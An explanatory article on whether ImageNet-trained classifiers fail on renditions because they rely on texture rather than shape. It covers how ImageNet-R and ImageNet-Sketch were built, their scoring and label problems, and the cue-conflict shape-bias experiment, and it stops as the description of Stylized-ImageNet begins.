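# ImageNet-R, ImageNet-Sketch and the question of texture versus shape in image classifiers

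## What does it mean to test a photograph classifier on drawings and renditions?

ImageNet-R and ImageNet-Sketch are sets of images for testing image classifiers, programs that name the object in a picture. Most classifiers in this line of research learn from photographs. The two test sets show the same kinds of objects in other forms. ImageNet-R has paintings, cartoons, sculptures, toys, tattoos and embroidery, and ImageNet-Sketch has line drawings. Researchers call any depiction of an object other than an ordinary photograph a rendition. Hendrycks, Dorundo and colleagues (2020) introduced ImageNet-R in *The Many Faces of Robustness* and found that a standard network misclassified 7.9% of photographs but 63.9% of renditions from the same 200 classes.

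A well-known explanation for the drop in accuracy is that these networks rely on surface texture, such as fur or brickwork, while people rely on shape. Whether it is correct matters beyond art, because a classifier in use will eventually be given images unlike its training images, and the right remedy depends on why it fails on them.

### ImageNet and ResNet-50

ImageNet is a large database of labelled photographs. Nearly all the work on renditions uses the 2012 version of the subset made for a yearly competition, which has 1,000 classes, including strawberry, radiator and 120 breeds of dog. *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues, 2014) describes how the organisers searched for each class name on several image search engines, in English and in translation, and then paid crowd workers to confirm that each picture contained the object. The training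 set has 1,281,167 images, with between 732 and 1,300 per class. The validation set, which researchers keep out of training and use for scoring, has another 50,000 images, with 50 per class.

A classifier gives every class a score for each image. Top-1 error is the percentage of test images for which the highest-scoring class is wrong. Top-5 error is the percentage for which the correct class is not among the five highest-scoring classes. Accuracy is 100% minus the error. Random guessing among 1,000 classes would give a top-1 error of 99.9%.

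The usual test subject is ResNet-50, a network design from *Deep Residual Learning for Image Recognition* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2015). It is a convolutional network, made mostly of layers of small filters. A filter is a little grid of numbers that slides across the image. At each position the network multiplies the pixel values under the grid by the grid's numbers and adds up the products. The sums form a map of where some pattern occurs, such as an edge at a certain angle. The next layer's filters work on those maps instead of on pixels, so they can respond to combinations of patterns. ResNet-50's first filters are 7 pixels wide, and the later ones are 3 or 1 positions wide. Shortcut connections add the input of each small group of layers to its output, which makes such a deep network easier to train. The final maps have shrunk to 7 by 7 positions. The network averages each map, and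 a last layer turns the averages into 1,000 class scores.

Training gradually adjusts the filters to lower the error on the training photographs. The procedure doesn't specify which properties of an object the filters should respond to, so they can respond to any regularity that separates the classes in those photographs. He and colleagues also used data augmentation, which meant training on altered copies of the images, made with random crops, mirror images and changes of colour.

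How much of the picture can one value in a map depend on? That region is the value's receptive field. Araujo, Norris and Sim (2019), in *Computing Receptive Fields of Convolutional Neural Networks*, gave its width for a network of L layers:

$$r = 1 + \sum_{l=1}^{L} (k_l - 1)\prod_{i=1}^{l-1} s_i$$

Here k is the width of a layer's filters and s is the step by which they move. Two layers of 3-wide filters moving one pixel at a time give 1 + 2 + 2 = 5 pixels. If the first layer's filters move two pixels at a time, the total is 1 + 2 + 4 = 7. For ResNet-50 the formula gives 483 pixels, more than twice the 224-pixel width of its usual input, so the final maps can in principle depend on the whole picture.

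Pixels near the centre of a receptive field influence the output more than those near its edge, because they reach it by many more paths through the layers. Luo, Li and colleagues (2017), in *Understanding the Effective Receptive Field in Deep Convolutional Neural Networks*, showed that this influence falls off roughly as a bell curve. In their simplest case, a plain stack of n identical layers, the region that matters, called the effective field, widens only as √n, while the theoretical field widens as n. Shortcut connections narrow the effective field further. In one network for labelling street scenes, with a theoretical field 505 pixels wide, they measured an effective field about 100 pixels wide before training and about 150 after. So a network of this kind starts out weighted towards local detail, though training can widen its effective field.

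### Measuring the loss

A distribution shift is a systematic difference between a model's training images and its test images. Snow on the lens would be one, and so would drawings in place of photographs. Test images are in-distribution if they come from the same source as the training images, as ImageNet's validation photographs do, and out-of-distribution if they come from a different one. The gap is the difference between the two error rates, in percentage points:

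$$\text{gap} = E_{\text{shifted}} - E_{\text{ordinary}}$$

Both errors have to be measured on the same classes. ImageNet-R covers only 200 of the 1,000 classes, which Hendrycks and colleagues chose partly so that mistakes would be egregious. With the full list, annotators would have had to tell a cartoon Norwich terrier from a cartoon Norfolk terrier. The validation photographs of those 200 classes are called ImageNet-200. ResNet-50's error on them is the 7.9% given above, so the gap is 63.9 − 7.9 = 56.0 points. Subtracting its 23.9% error over all 1,000 classes instead would give a gap of only 40 points.

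The gap can also shrink because a classifier gets worse at recognizing ordinary photographs. In the same experiments, adversarial training, which trains a network on images with small perturbations chosen to make it fail, narrowed the gap to 43.5 points. The error on renditions rose to 68.6%, but the error on ordinary photographs rose by more, to 25.1%.

Much of the research on renditions also reports results on a different kind of shift. Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019), in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*, built ImageNet-C by applying 15 synthetic corruptions to the validation photographs, each at five levels of severity. Noise, blur, fog, pixelation and JPEG compression are among them. Some corruptions do more damage than others, so the score compares a model's errors with those of AlexNet, an older and weaker convolutional network. For a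 model f and a corruption c, with E the top-1 error at severity s, the corruption error is

$$CE_c^f = \frac{\sum_{s=1}^{5} E_{s,c}^f}{\sum_{s=1}^{5} E_{s,c}^{\text{AlexNet}}}$$

and the mean corruption error, or mCE, is the average over the 15 corruptions, written as a percentage:

$$mCE^f = \frac{100}{15}\sum_{c=1}^{15} CE_c^f$$

A lower mCE is better, and AlexNet's is 100 by definition. ResNet-50's mCE of 76.7 means that its errors are about three quarters of AlexNet's, averaged over the corruptions, not that it gets 76.7% of the images wrong. A model can score above 100, and the small network SqueezeNet scores 104.4. Part of ResNet-50's lead comes from being better on clean photographs, where AlexNet's error is 43.5%. Hendrycks and Dietterich also computed a version that counts only the rise above each model's clean error, and it showed almost no progress from AlexNet to ResNet.

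Corrupting a photograph leaves the object's outline mostly intact. A rendition completely replaces the object's surface appearance, and a cartoon may also distort its outline.

### Texture and shape

*ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture* (Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues, 2018) gives the definitions that most people in this debate use. A texture is an image region whose statistics are the same throughout. For example, two small windows cut from different parts of a picture of elephant skin have much the same mix of greys and creases. Shape is the set of contours that describe an object's three-dimensional form, including those inside the silhouette, such as the edge of an ear lying across an elephant's head.

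Shape also comes at different scales. Global shape is the arrangement of the whole object, such as an elephant's trunk in front, four thick legs below and large body between them. Local shape is the form of a small part, such as the tip of a tusk. A network with a small effective receptive field could respond to tusk tips without detecting how the animal's parts are arranged.

Local shape also blurs the distinction between texture and shape. A single bottle is not a texture, because the image statistics at its neck differ from those at its base. But if bottles standing side by side fill the frame, any reasonably large window contains about the same assortment of necks, caps and labels. By the definition above, the picture is then a texture, although each object in it still has the shape of a bottle. Geirhos and colleagues used pictures like this as their texture images for some man-made objects.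 A network that classifies one of these pictures as a bottle may well be responding to the contours of the bottles.

### Why renditions make an informative test

ImageNet's makers told their annotators to collect "photos only, no painting, no drawings, etc." A few classes still contain many renditions, including triceratops, which no one could photograph alive. But for most objects, a network trained on ImageNet has had little chance to learn what an embroidered or painted version looks like.

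People easily recognise objects in drawings. The usual evidence is a set of experiments by the psychologists Irving Biederman and Ginny Ju, which Biederman described in 1987 and the pair published in 1988. Participants saw a common object for 50 to 100 milliseconds, either in a colour photograph or in a simplified line drawing. In three experiments they named the object, and in a fourth they said whether a given name matched it. Responses to photographs were 11 milliseconds faster on average, but the error rate was 3.9% higher. Colour gave no advantage even for objects like bananas, where it is a strong clue. Hendrycks and colleagues cite this work to show that people recognise scenes from line drawings as quickly and accurately as from photographs, but the pictures were of single objects. Biederman thought the result probably held only where edges have high contrast.

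Biederman was defending his theory that people recognise objects from the edges of a few simple parts, and later findings are more mixed. Salmon, Matheson and McMullen (2014), in *Photographs of manipulable objects are named more quickly than the same objects*, had 46 people name 222 objects as photographs and as line drawings. People named objects that can be grasped and used with one hand faster from photographs, but the format made no difference for other objects. *Examining the influence of picture format on children’s naming responses* reviews earlier work with adults, including experiments in which colour and photographic detail made naming faster and more accurate. Recordings of brain activity fit the view that edges carry much of the information. *The roles of edge-based and surface-based information in the dynamic neural representation* reports that line drawings of animals, tools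 and fruits evoke activity similar to that for colour photographs between 175 and 305 milliseconds after the picture appears. Yao, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *Distinguishing the roles of edge, color, and other surface information*, found that the edges in line drawings were enough to produce brain signals that distinguished broad categories of scene.

So "as quickly and accurately" is a little too strong as a general rule, but the disagreement is about how much photographs help people who can recognize objects in either format. In a related experiment that Biederman describes, people named complete line drawings of 36 familiar objects, shown for a tenth of a second, with hardly any errors. The comparison with ResNet-50 is loose because 36 familiar objects make an easier test than 200 ImageNet classes. Still, the result shows that a plain line drawing can hold enough information to identify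 an object. If a classifier fails on such a drawing, the reason is probably the kind of information it has learned to use.

### The texture account

According to the texture account, networks trained on ImageNet fail on renditions because they classify mainly by texture and only weakly by global shape. A plush elephant has roughly the shape of an elephant but the surface of a blanket, and the network relies on the surface. If this causal hypothesis is right, then among networks that do equally well on photographs, those that depend less on texture should do better on renditions. Training that makes texture useless as a clue should reduce errors on renditions, and networks should tend to mistake the object for something with a similar surface. It would count against the account if researchers could push a network towards shape without improving its results on renditions, or if some other kind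 of training greatly improved those results while the network went on using texture as before. Equally bad results on renditions that keep the object's natural texture, such as highly realistic paintings, would also be hard to reconcile with it.

The account is plausible partly because a network can do well on ImageNet using only local detail. Geirhos and colleagues report results for BagNets, variants of ResNet-50 with a capped receptive field. With a cap of 33 by 33 pixels, a BagNet reaches 86.4% top-5 accuracy on ImageNet, and with 9 by 9 pixels it still reaches 70.0%, against 92.9% for the ordinary ResNet-50. No BagNet can detect the global shape of an object that fills the frame. The training photographs therefore put only modest pressure on a network to learn global shape, though an unrestricted ResNet-50 may still learn more of it than it needs.

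Poor results on drawings do not by themselves show whether a classifier relies on texture or shape. Geirhos and colleagues tested four ImageNet networks on black silhouettes and edge drawings of objects that the same networks had classified correctly as photographs. The networks were far less accurate than human participants, with the largest gap on the edge drawings. The texture account predicts this, but the researchers pointed out that the networks had not been trained on such images, and that networks tend to do badly on any unfamiliar image statistics. A network that relied entirely on shape in photographs might still fail on a pencil sketch, because a thin dark line on white paper is not the kind of edge its filters learned to detect.

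## How were ImageNet-R and ImageNet-Sketch assembled, and what are their flaws?

ImageNet-Sketch is the older of the two sets. *Learning Robust Global Representations by Penalizing Local Predictive Power* (Wang, Ge and colleagues, 2019) introduced it as a set of drawings that could test any ImageNet classifier without changes to the classifier. It covers all 1,000 ImageNet classes, while the other sketch collections the paper cites had 7, 125 and 345 classes.

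### Building ImageNet-Sketch

To build ImageNet-Sketch, Wang et al. searched Google Images for "sketch of" followed by each standard class name, set the colour filter to black and white, and took 100 results per class. They then deleted irrelevant pictures and pictures of similar but different classes by hand. If fewer than 50 drawings of a class remained, they added flipped and rotated copies. They do not report how many classes needed these copies.

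Wang and colleagues report 50,000 images, 50 per class, and the README of their repository, *ImageNet Sketch* (Wang, Ge and colleagues, 2019), gives the same figure. The released set is slightly larger. TensorFlow's dataset catalogue lists 50,889 images, though it also describes them as 50 for each of 1,000 classes, which would total 50,000.

The original results fit the larger number. Wang and colleagues compared AlexNet with a modified version of it, and counted 5,025 drawings that both networks classified correctly, 1,098 that only AlexNet got right and 1,617 that only the modified network got right. AlexNet's 6,123 correct answers and 12.04% accuracy imply a set of 6,123 / 0.1204 ≈ 50,860 images. The modified network's 6,642 correct answers and 13.06% accuracy imply almost the same size. With 50,000 images, the accuracies would have been 12.25% and 13.28%. So the extra images were probably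 there from the start, and "50 per class" is only approximate, though the difference hardly affects scores.

The flipped and rotated copies are a slightly bigger problem. A mirrored drawing tests almost nothing new, so the set has fewer independent images than its size suggests. The copies are also in the classes for which good sketches were hardest to find.

### The method it was built to test

Wang and colleagues' paper was mainly about a modified network. They wanted to stop classifiers from relying on small patches of an image, and their technique, patch-wise adversarial regularisation (PAR), penalises a network when the image's class can be predicted from single patches.

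PAR attaches a small side classifier to an early layer of the network. The side classifier predicts the class of the whole image from the layer's outputs at one position, which describe a single patch of pixels. PAR uses the same side classifier at every position, because a patch that reveals the class can appear anywhere. During training, the side classifier learns to predict the class as well as it can, while the early layer learns to make those predictions fail. The whole network is also trained to classify the object correctly.

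Write g for the early layer, with adjustable weights δ, and f for the rest of the network, with weights θ. The side classifier is h, with weights φ, and the maps have m by n positions. The loss ℓ is a number that grows as an answer gets worse. For images X with labels y, the main network solves

$$\min_{\delta,\theta}\ \mathbb{E}\left[\ell\big(f(g(X;\delta);\theta),y\big)-\frac{\lambda}{mn}\sum_{i,j}\ell\big(h(g(X;\delta)_{i,j};\phi),y\big)\right]$$

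while the side classifier solves

$$\min_{\phi}\ \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\lambda}{mn}\sum_{i,j}\ell\big(h(g(X;\delta)_{i,j};\phi),y\big)\right]$$

Because of the minus sign in the first line, the main network's total loss falls when the side classifier's loss rises, so the two are trained against each other. The constant λ sets the weight of this term relative to classifying the whole image correctly. Suppose a patch of black and white stripes is enough to identify a zebra. The side classifier learns this, and the early filters then change until one patch is no longer enough. Later layers can still recognise the zebra, but only by combining information from several positions.

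Wang and colleagues took an AlexNet already trained on ImageNet and gave it five more passes through the photographs with the penalty switched on. Top-1 accuracy on the sketches rose from 12.04% to 13.06%, and top-5 accuracy from 24.80% to 26.27%. The network got 1,617 drawings right that it had previously got wrong, and 1,098 wrong that it had previously got right. That difference is too large to be luck, but the improvement is small. AlexNet gets about 56% of ordinary photographs right, so PAR recovered about one point of a 44-point loss. An earlier method, HEX, reached 12.92% top-1 accuracy and had slightly better top-5 accuracy than PAR. Three variants of PAR, with a stronger side classifier, a wider patch or a later layer, did slightly worse than the basic version.

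The paper also gives examples of drawings that PAR classified correctly and AlexNet did not. AlexNet called a stethoscope a hook, a tricycle a safety pin and an Afghan hound a mop. Wang and colleagues suggest that it was responding to local patterns, which seems right, but only the hound looks like a confusion of textures. The stethoscope's curved tube resembles a hook in its local shape. These examples are evidence that AlexNet neglects an object's overall arrangement, which is a broader claim than that it prefers texture.

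### Building ImageNet-R

Hendrycks and colleagues built ImageNet-R by collecting 30,000 images for 200 ImageNet classes, mainly from Flickr. They searched by style, with terms such as "cartoons", "graffiti", "embroidery", "origami", "plush objects", "tattoos" and "video game". Workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a site for small paid tasks, then selected the suitable images using a modified version of the interface for ImageNetV2, a second set of test photographs collected to match ImageNet's own. Graduate students reviewed the remaining images.

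The 200 classes were chosen to make mistakes egregious, and most of them do, such as goldfish, scorpion, lighthouse, harp, pizza and volcano. But 31 are dog breeds, and some of those are closely related. The list has both whippet and Italian greyhound, and both toy poodle and standard poodle. The two poodles differ mostly in size, which may be impossible to judge from a cartoon. Many people would therefore make some of the same errors that classifiers make on ImageNet-R.

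ImageNet-R also includes the line drawings from ImageNet-Sketch for its classes. Hendrycks and colleagues left out horizontally mirrored duplicates, entirely black images, and the drawings for one class, "pirate ship", which Wang and colleagues had collected incorrectly. They don't explain the error, but ImageNet's full name for the class is "pirate, pirate ship", so the search may well have returned drawings of pirates. ImageNet-R still has a pirate ship class, with images from elsewhere.

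Because of this overlap, the two test sets aren't independent, and when a technique improves both scores, part of the gain is counted twice. Hendrycks and colleagues give no counts by style, but ImageNet-Sketch has about 51 images per class, so 199 classes would supply about 10,100 drawings before the removals. At most, then, roughly a third of ImageNet-R comes from ImageNet-Sketch. If the true share were close to that, a method that raised accuracy on these drawings by nine points and did nothing for paintings, toys or sculptures would still gain about three points on ImageNet-R.

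### Scoring over 200 classes

ImageNet-R covers 200 of the 1,000 ImageNet classes, and its evaluation ignores a classifier's scores for the other 800. The highest-scoring class among the 200 is taken as the answer. Suppose a network shown a cartoon goldfish gives its highest score to tench, another fish, and its second highest to goldfish. Tench is not among the 200 classes, so the answer becomes goldfish and counts as correct. On ImageNet-Sketch, which uses all 1,000 classes, the same scores would count as a mistake.

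The comparison photographs, ImageNet-200, get the same treatment. ResNet-50 misclassifies 7.9% of these 10,000 photographs and 63.9% of the 30,000 renditions. Its 36.1% accuracy on the renditions is still far above the 0.5% expected from random guessing among 200 classes.

AlexNet's 12% accuracy on ImageNet-Sketch and ResNet-50's 36% on ImageNet-R do not show that line drawings are harder to classify than other renditions, because the networks are different and ImageNet-Sketch has five times as many classes.

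### Was ImageNet-R chosen to defeat ResNet-50?

Two descriptions of ImageNet-R suggest that models score low on it partly because of how its images were chosen. According to TensorFlow's catalogue entry, the set contains only images that ResNet-50 models misclassify. *DualPrompt* (2022), a paper on training models on a sequence of tasks, says the set includes hard examples from ImageNet itself. Hendrycks and colleagues describe neither step, and the ResNet-50 they tested classified more than a third of the images correctly, so the images can't have been filtered against that model in the way the catalogue describes. The most likely explanation is a mix-up with ImageNet-A, a set of photographs that did go through such a filter and of which ResNet-50 classifies 2.2% correctly.

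*DualPrompt* also split ImageNet-R into 24,000 training images and 6,000 test images. Scores on that version, known as Split ImageNet-R, come from models that have trained on renditions, so they don't measure how well a model trained only on photographs classifies renditions.

Besides lowering the scores, a failure filter would have collected labelling errors, because a model that classifies a mislabelled image correctly is marked wrong. *Hard or Mislabeled?* (Guo, 2026) showed this effect in ImageNet's validation photographs. One careful relabelling found wrong labels on 11.1% of all the photographs, and on 61% of those that 66 different classifiers all got wrong.

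The same study examined ImageNet-Hard, a benchmark that pools several ImageNet-style sets and keeps only images that the model CLIP fails to classify in any of 324 zoomed crops. One person checked a sample and found that 34% of the sketches whose labels could be judged right or wrong were mislabelled. The rate in ImageNet-Sketch as a whole, without this filter, is probably much lower.

### Wrong labels

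Volkov, Kisel and colleagues (2026) give the best available estimate for the full sets in *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever*. They trained seven annotators to relabel all 50,000 validation photographs and found that about 12% of the original labels were wrong. They did not relabel the renditions, but looked at the images on which GPT-5.4 and SigLIP2-g, two models that tend to make different errors, gave the same answer.

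When the models agreed on an answer, it was wrong 4.74% of the time on the relabelled photographs and contradicted the label 13.38% of the time on ImageNet-Sketch. Volkov and colleagues attribute the 8.64-point difference to bad labels. The models agreed on 33,120 sketches, so the difference corresponds to 2,861 images, or 5.6% of the whole set. The same calculation for ImageNet-R, using photographs of its own 200 classes, gives 456 images, or 1.5%.

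Volkov and colleagues call these figures lower bounds because they leave out every image on which the models disagreed, about a quarter of ImageNet-R and a third of ImageNet-Sketch. But the calculation assumes that the two models make shared mistakes as often on drawings as on photographs, which is doubtful. On 410 validation images that the annotators had marked as renditions, GPT-5.4 was 2.3 points less accurate than on single-label images in general, and SigLIP2-g was 3.8 points less accurate. Some of the supposed label errors may therefore be the models' own. The estimates could be too low or too high, but it seems fairly safe to say that ImageNet-Sketch has the worse labels, because it has five times as many classes to confuse and its makers missed a whole category of wrong drawings.

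Labeling mistakes on this scale can't explain the poor results of ImageNet-trained networks. Correcting 456 labels could lower ResNet-50's error rate on ImageNet-R by at most 1.5 percentage points. Such mistakes matter more when two very accurate models differ by a point or two on ImageNet-Sketch.

### Ordinary photographs in the test sets

*In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization* (Mayilvahanan, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2024) looked for the opposite mistake, ordinary photographs in sets that should contain none. The researchers sorted 1,000 images from each set by hand and ran automatic classifiers over the full sets.

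| Set and method | Ordinary photograph | Ambiguous | Rendition |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-R, by hand | 2.2% | 11.9% | 85.9% |
| ImageNet-R, automatic | 9.8% | 25.8% | 64.4% |
| ImageNet-Sketch, by hand | 4.9% | 1.4% | 93.7% |
| ImageNet-Sketch, automatic | 3.7% | 11.0% | 85.3% |

Mayilvahanan and colleagues identify ImageNet-R as one of the more contaminated test sets, estimating from an automatic count that at least 5% of its images are ordinary photographs rather than renditions. By hand, they found fewer than half as many photographs in ImageNet-R as in ImageNet-Sketch. The hand count seems more accurate, because the automatic classifiers are probably unreliable on pictures of solid objects such as toys and sculptures, which are photographs of renditions.

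Stray photographs make the test easier, so removing them would widen the gap. If ResNet-50 misclassifies 7.9% of the ordinary photographs in ImageNet-R, as it does elsewhere, then its error on the remaining images is about 65.2% using the hand count, or 70.0% using the automatic count. The published error of 63.9% is, if anything, slightly too low.

Mayilvahanan and colleagues also released cleaned versions of both sets, with 15,847 images left from ImageNet-R and 34,564 from ImageNet-Sketch. These versions need some care in any argument about texture, because the labelling rule was based on texture. A picture with fine surface detail counted as natural, and one with flat or simplified surfaces counted as a rendition. The cleaning would therefore tend to remove very realistic paintings, which are among the most useful images for testing the texture account.

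ImageNet also contains some renditions. The automatic classifiers marked 1.2% of its training images, about 15,000 pictures, as renditions. To see whether these mattered, Mayilvahanan and colleagues trained ResNet-50s on ImageNet images that their classifier had marked as natural, and compared them with others trained on equally large random samples of ImageNet. The two groups did about equally well on renditions. It is therefore reasonable to treat ImageNet as a set of photographs, but not collections gathered from the web at large, which contain many renditions.

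### What changes besides texture

Even a perfectly labelled set of drawings would differ from photographs in several ways at once. In ImageNet-Sketch the most obvious is colour, which the search filter removed. Wang and colleagues provide some evidence of the effect of colour alone from a test on CIFAR-10, a set of very small pictures in ten classes. A ResNet-50 that classified about 92% of the normal pictures correctly scored 87.7% when they were turned to grey, and only 62.8% when their colours were inverted, as in a photographic negative. Inverting the colours preserves every contour and the pattern of fur or feathers, yet accuracy fell by about 29 points. CIFAR-10 is very different from ImageNet, but the result shows that a large drop doesn't have to mean that a network wasn't using shape.

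Colour also makes PAR's results harder to interpret. On PACS, a seven-class collection of photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches, Wang and colleagues trained on three styles and tested on the fourth. The version of PAR that acts on the second layer scored 64.1% on sketches, against 54.0% for the AlexNet baseline. It gained 1.9 to 5.2 points on the other three styles. They point out that sketches are the only style without colour, and that colour is usually local information. A penalty on local information discourages a network from using colour as well as texture, so the improvement can't be attributed solely to reduced reliance on texture.

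Backgrounds change too. Wang and colleagues note that people photograph sea turtles in the sea and tortoises on land, so the surroundings help a classifier tell them apart, but a pencil drawing on blank paper has no such surroundings. In ImageNet-R, a tattoo has skin around it and a plush toy may be sitting on a sofa, and either background could lead a network to the wrong class.

Sketches can also distort an object's shape. *The Sketchy Database* (Sangkloy, Burnell and colleagues, 2016), which covers a different collection of sketches, describes how people exaggerate an elephant's ears, put a smile on a spider or reduce limbs to sticks. Other people can usually still recognise these drawings, but a network that had learned the exact proportions of real elephants might fail because it relied on shape too literally. Cartoons and origami in ImageNet-R pose the same difficulty. Because people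 chose the images in both sets, drawings too abstract for a person to recognise were unlikely to be included, which biases any comparison between people and networks in people's favour.

ImageNet-R mixes many styles, which makes these effects hard to separate. A photograph of a plush elephant still has natural lighting and solid form, and differs from a photograph of a real elephant mainly in its surface and some proportions. A cartoon elephant may differ in surface, colours, shading, background and outline all at once. Hendrycks and colleagues report one error rate for all the styles, so their 63.9% could mean that the classifier does about equally badly on every style, or that it fails almost completely on some and does fairly well on others.

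## How was texture bias measured, and what did Stylized-ImageNet change?

Drawings differ from photographs in many ways, so researchers who wanted to test whether classifiers relied on texture needed images in which texture and shape indicated different classes. Two findings had already made them suspect this reliance.

### Early hints

Ballester and Araujo (2016), in *On the Performance of GoogLeNet and AlexNet Applied to Sketches*, tested AlexNet and GoogLeNet, another convolutional network trained on ImageNet, on crowd-sourced sketches of everyday things. They used 80 sketches in each of nine categories, including airplane, cat and truck. They made the task easier by merging ImageNet's narrow classes, so that any of 118 dog classes counted as a dog, but both networks still failed almost completely. AlexNet's ten likeliest answers included "safety pin" for 79 of the 80 airplanes, and GoogLeNet's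 included "hook, claw" for all 80. Mostly the same thin, wiry objects came up in every category.

Ballester and Araujo also recorded where each network ranked the correct label among all 1,000 classes. AlexNet ranked the only horse class 724th on average, while a random order would put it about 500th. Birds ranked much higher, at 27th, and the researchers suggest that ImageNet's many bird photographs helped. But 60 ImageNet classes counted as birds, and a random order would put the highest-ranked of them about 16th. If the researchers recorded only the highest-ranked bird class, the bird result is no evidence of recognition either.

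Geirhos and colleagues cite this work as a sign that networks need texture, but the mistakes don't look like confusions of texture. Safety pins and sketches both consist mostly of thin lines, which suggests that the networks were responding to the local shape of the pen strokes.

The other hint came from BagNets, the variants of ResNet-50 with a capped receptive field. Brendel and Bethge (2019), in *Approximating CNNs with Bag-of-local-Features models works surprisingly well on ImageNet*, built them to see how well a classifier could do with small patches alone. They capped the field at 9, 17 or 33 pixels by replacing many of ResNet-50's 3-wide filters with 1-wide ones. The network describes each patch with 2,048 numbers, and a weighted sum of those numbers gives the patch's evidence for a class. The score for the whole image is the average over its patches. If there are N patches x, φ is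 the description of a patch and w the weights for class c, the score is

$$\ell_c = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{p=1}^{N} w_c\cdot\phi(x_p)$$

This sum does not depend on where each patch lies in the image. Brendel and Bethge point out that a picture of five loose wheels would give such a model more evidence for "bike" than a normal photograph of a bicycle.

Even so, the 17-pixel BagNet reaches about 80% top-5 accuracy on ImageNet, roughly as good as AlexNet. Brendel and Bethge looked at the patches that contributed most to BagNets' classifications. BagNets often identify the tench, a fish that anglers hold up for the camera, by fingers in front of a greenish background. They identify flamingos by the beak and book jackets by the text on the cover, so they mistake printed T-shirts for books. Fingers, letters and beaks are small shapes, not textures in the sense of uniform image statistics. BagNets therefore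 show that a classifier can do well on ImageNet without global shape, but not that texture is enough.

They also don't show that ordinary networks work the same way, so Brendel and Bethge tested this with an algorithm that scrambles a picture while keeping the statistics of its local features. The accuracy of VGG-16, a plain stack of convolutional layers, fell only from 90.1% to 79.4% on the scrambled pictures, many of which people found very hard to recognize. In another test, they masked patches of an image one at a time and then all together. For a BagNet, the evidence lost in the joint masking equals the sum of the separate losses, because distant patches don't interact. This was nearly true of VGG-16 when the patches were more than about 30 pixels apart, but deeper networks showed stronger interactions. The scrambling algorithm doesn't work for ResNets. The comparison with BagNets therefore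 fits VGG-16 fairly well and ResNet-50 less well. Brendel and Bethge still predicted that networks trained on photographs would "inevitably fail" on cartoon-like images, which lack the local features the networks depend on.

### The cue-conflict experiment

Geirhos and colleagues tested the preference for texture directly. They made images with the shape of one object and the texture of another, and recorded whether people and networks named the object that matched the shape or the one that matched the texture. Their best-known example is a cat with the skin of an elephant. ResNet-50 gives "Indian elephant" a probability of 63.9%, and its next two answers are a lemur and a black swan.

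The experiment used 16 broad categories: five animals, such as cats and elephants, five vehicles, and six everyday objects, such as clocks and knives. The researchers collected 160 pictures of single objects on white backgrounds, ten per category, and 48 pictures of textures, three per category. They replaced any picture that AlexNet, GoogLeNet, VGG-16 or ResNet-50 got wrong, so all four networks could recognise every object picture and every texture picture on its own.

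The researchers combined two pictures using iterative style transfer, a method developed by Leon Gatys and colleagues. It starts with an image and repeatedly adjusts the pixels to meet two targets inside a trained network. The network's responses at each position should resemble its responses to the object picture, and the correlations between its feature maps should match those for the texture picture. The correlations record which patterns occur together but not where, so the finished image has the layout of the object and the surface of the texture.

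The researchers made five images for each of the 256 pairings of a shape category with a texture category, 1,280 in all. In 80 of these, the two categories are the same, such as a bicycle shape with a bicycle texture. They excluded those from the analysis, leaving 1,200 images in which shape and texture conflict.

Ten people took part in the main condition, after practising on ordinary photographs. In each trial they saw a small square for 300 milliseconds, then the image, then a noise pattern for 200 milliseconds. The noise was meant to limit feedback from later to earlier stages of the visual system, because the networks have no such feedback. Participants then had 1.5 seconds to click on one of 16 icons. They were told to "click on the object category that you see" and that there was no right or wrong answer.

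The paper gives two figures for how long the image was visible, 300 milliseconds in the main text and 200 in the appendix. The shorter one is probably correct, because it makes each trial 2.2 seconds long, so 1,280 trials take the 47 minutes reported in the appendix.

### Calculating shape bias

An answer can match the shape, the texture or neither. Shape bias uses only the answers that match one of the two:

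$$\text{shape bias} = \frac{N_{\text{shape}}}{N_{\text{shape}}+N_{\text{texture}}}$$

Suppose a network names the shape in 150 of the 1,200 images, the texture in 450 and something else in 600. Its shape bias is 150 / (150 + 450) = 25%, although it named the shape in only 12.5% of the images. A much weaker network with 15 shape answers, 45 texture answers and 1,140 others would also have a shape bias of 25%. The measure is the proportion of shape answers among those that match either the shape or the texture, so it doesn't show how well a network recognises either.

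The formula leaves out many answers. Chen, Agarwal and Nguyen (2020), in *The shape and simplicity biases of adversarially robust ImageNet-trained CNNs*, ran six networks on the same 1,200 images and got between 669 and 877 answers per network that matched either cue, which leaves out 27% to 44% of the images. Geirhos and colleagues acknowledge that style transfer made a substantial fraction of the images hard to recognise for both people and networks.

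People had a shape bias of 95.9%. The figure was 42.9% for AlexNet, 31.2% for GoogLeNet, 22.1% for ResNet-50 and 17.2% for VGG-16, so all four networks had a texture bias.

The ranking of the networks is less certain than the contrast with people. Chen and colleagues got only 26.4% for AlexNet and 25.1% for GoogLeNet, using copies from the software library PyTorch, while Geirhos and colleagues had used copies from an older library, Caffe. Both teams used PyTorch's copy of ResNet-50, and their results for it agree to within a tenth of a point. Two trained copies of the same design can apparently differ by 16 points, so small differences between designs may not mean much.

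Several control experiments support the main result. Ten more people who were told to answer by shape gave almost the same answers as the original ten. Another ten who were told to answer by texture still had a substantial shape bias, so people find it hard to ignore shape even when they try. A very deep network, a very compact one and a ResNet-101 trained on Open Images instead of ImageNet also had a texture bias.

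Geirhos and colleagues also created the conflict between texture and shape without style transfer, by cutting a texture picture to the outline of an object. People again answered mostly by shape, but the networks' texture bias was less pronounced. The researchers found these images much harder to interpret because they don't separate texture from shape as cleanly. Still, the difference suggests that the size of the bias depends partly on how the images are made.

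Simpler tests were harder to interpret. Removing the colour from the 160 object pictures made no real difference to how well people or networks recognised them. The networks did badly on the silhouettes and edge drawings, but possibly because such pictures were unfamiliar. Chen and colleagues later cut silhouettes automatically from ImageNet photographs that ResNet-50 had classified correctly, and it recognised only 4% of them, but unfamiliarity could also explain that result.

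Geirhos and colleagues devised the cue-conflict images to avoid this problem, because they have the dense detail of a photograph. That helps, but a cat with elephant skin is also unlike anything in ImageNet, and later researchers have questioned whether the test shows what a network relies on in normal images.

### How Stylized-ImageNet was made

Networks may use texture because it is enough for ImageNet. If so, training them on images with uninformative texture should push them towards shape. To test this, Geirhos and colleagues created Stylized-ImageNet (SIN) by repainting every ImageNet training and validation image in the style of a randomly chosen painting.

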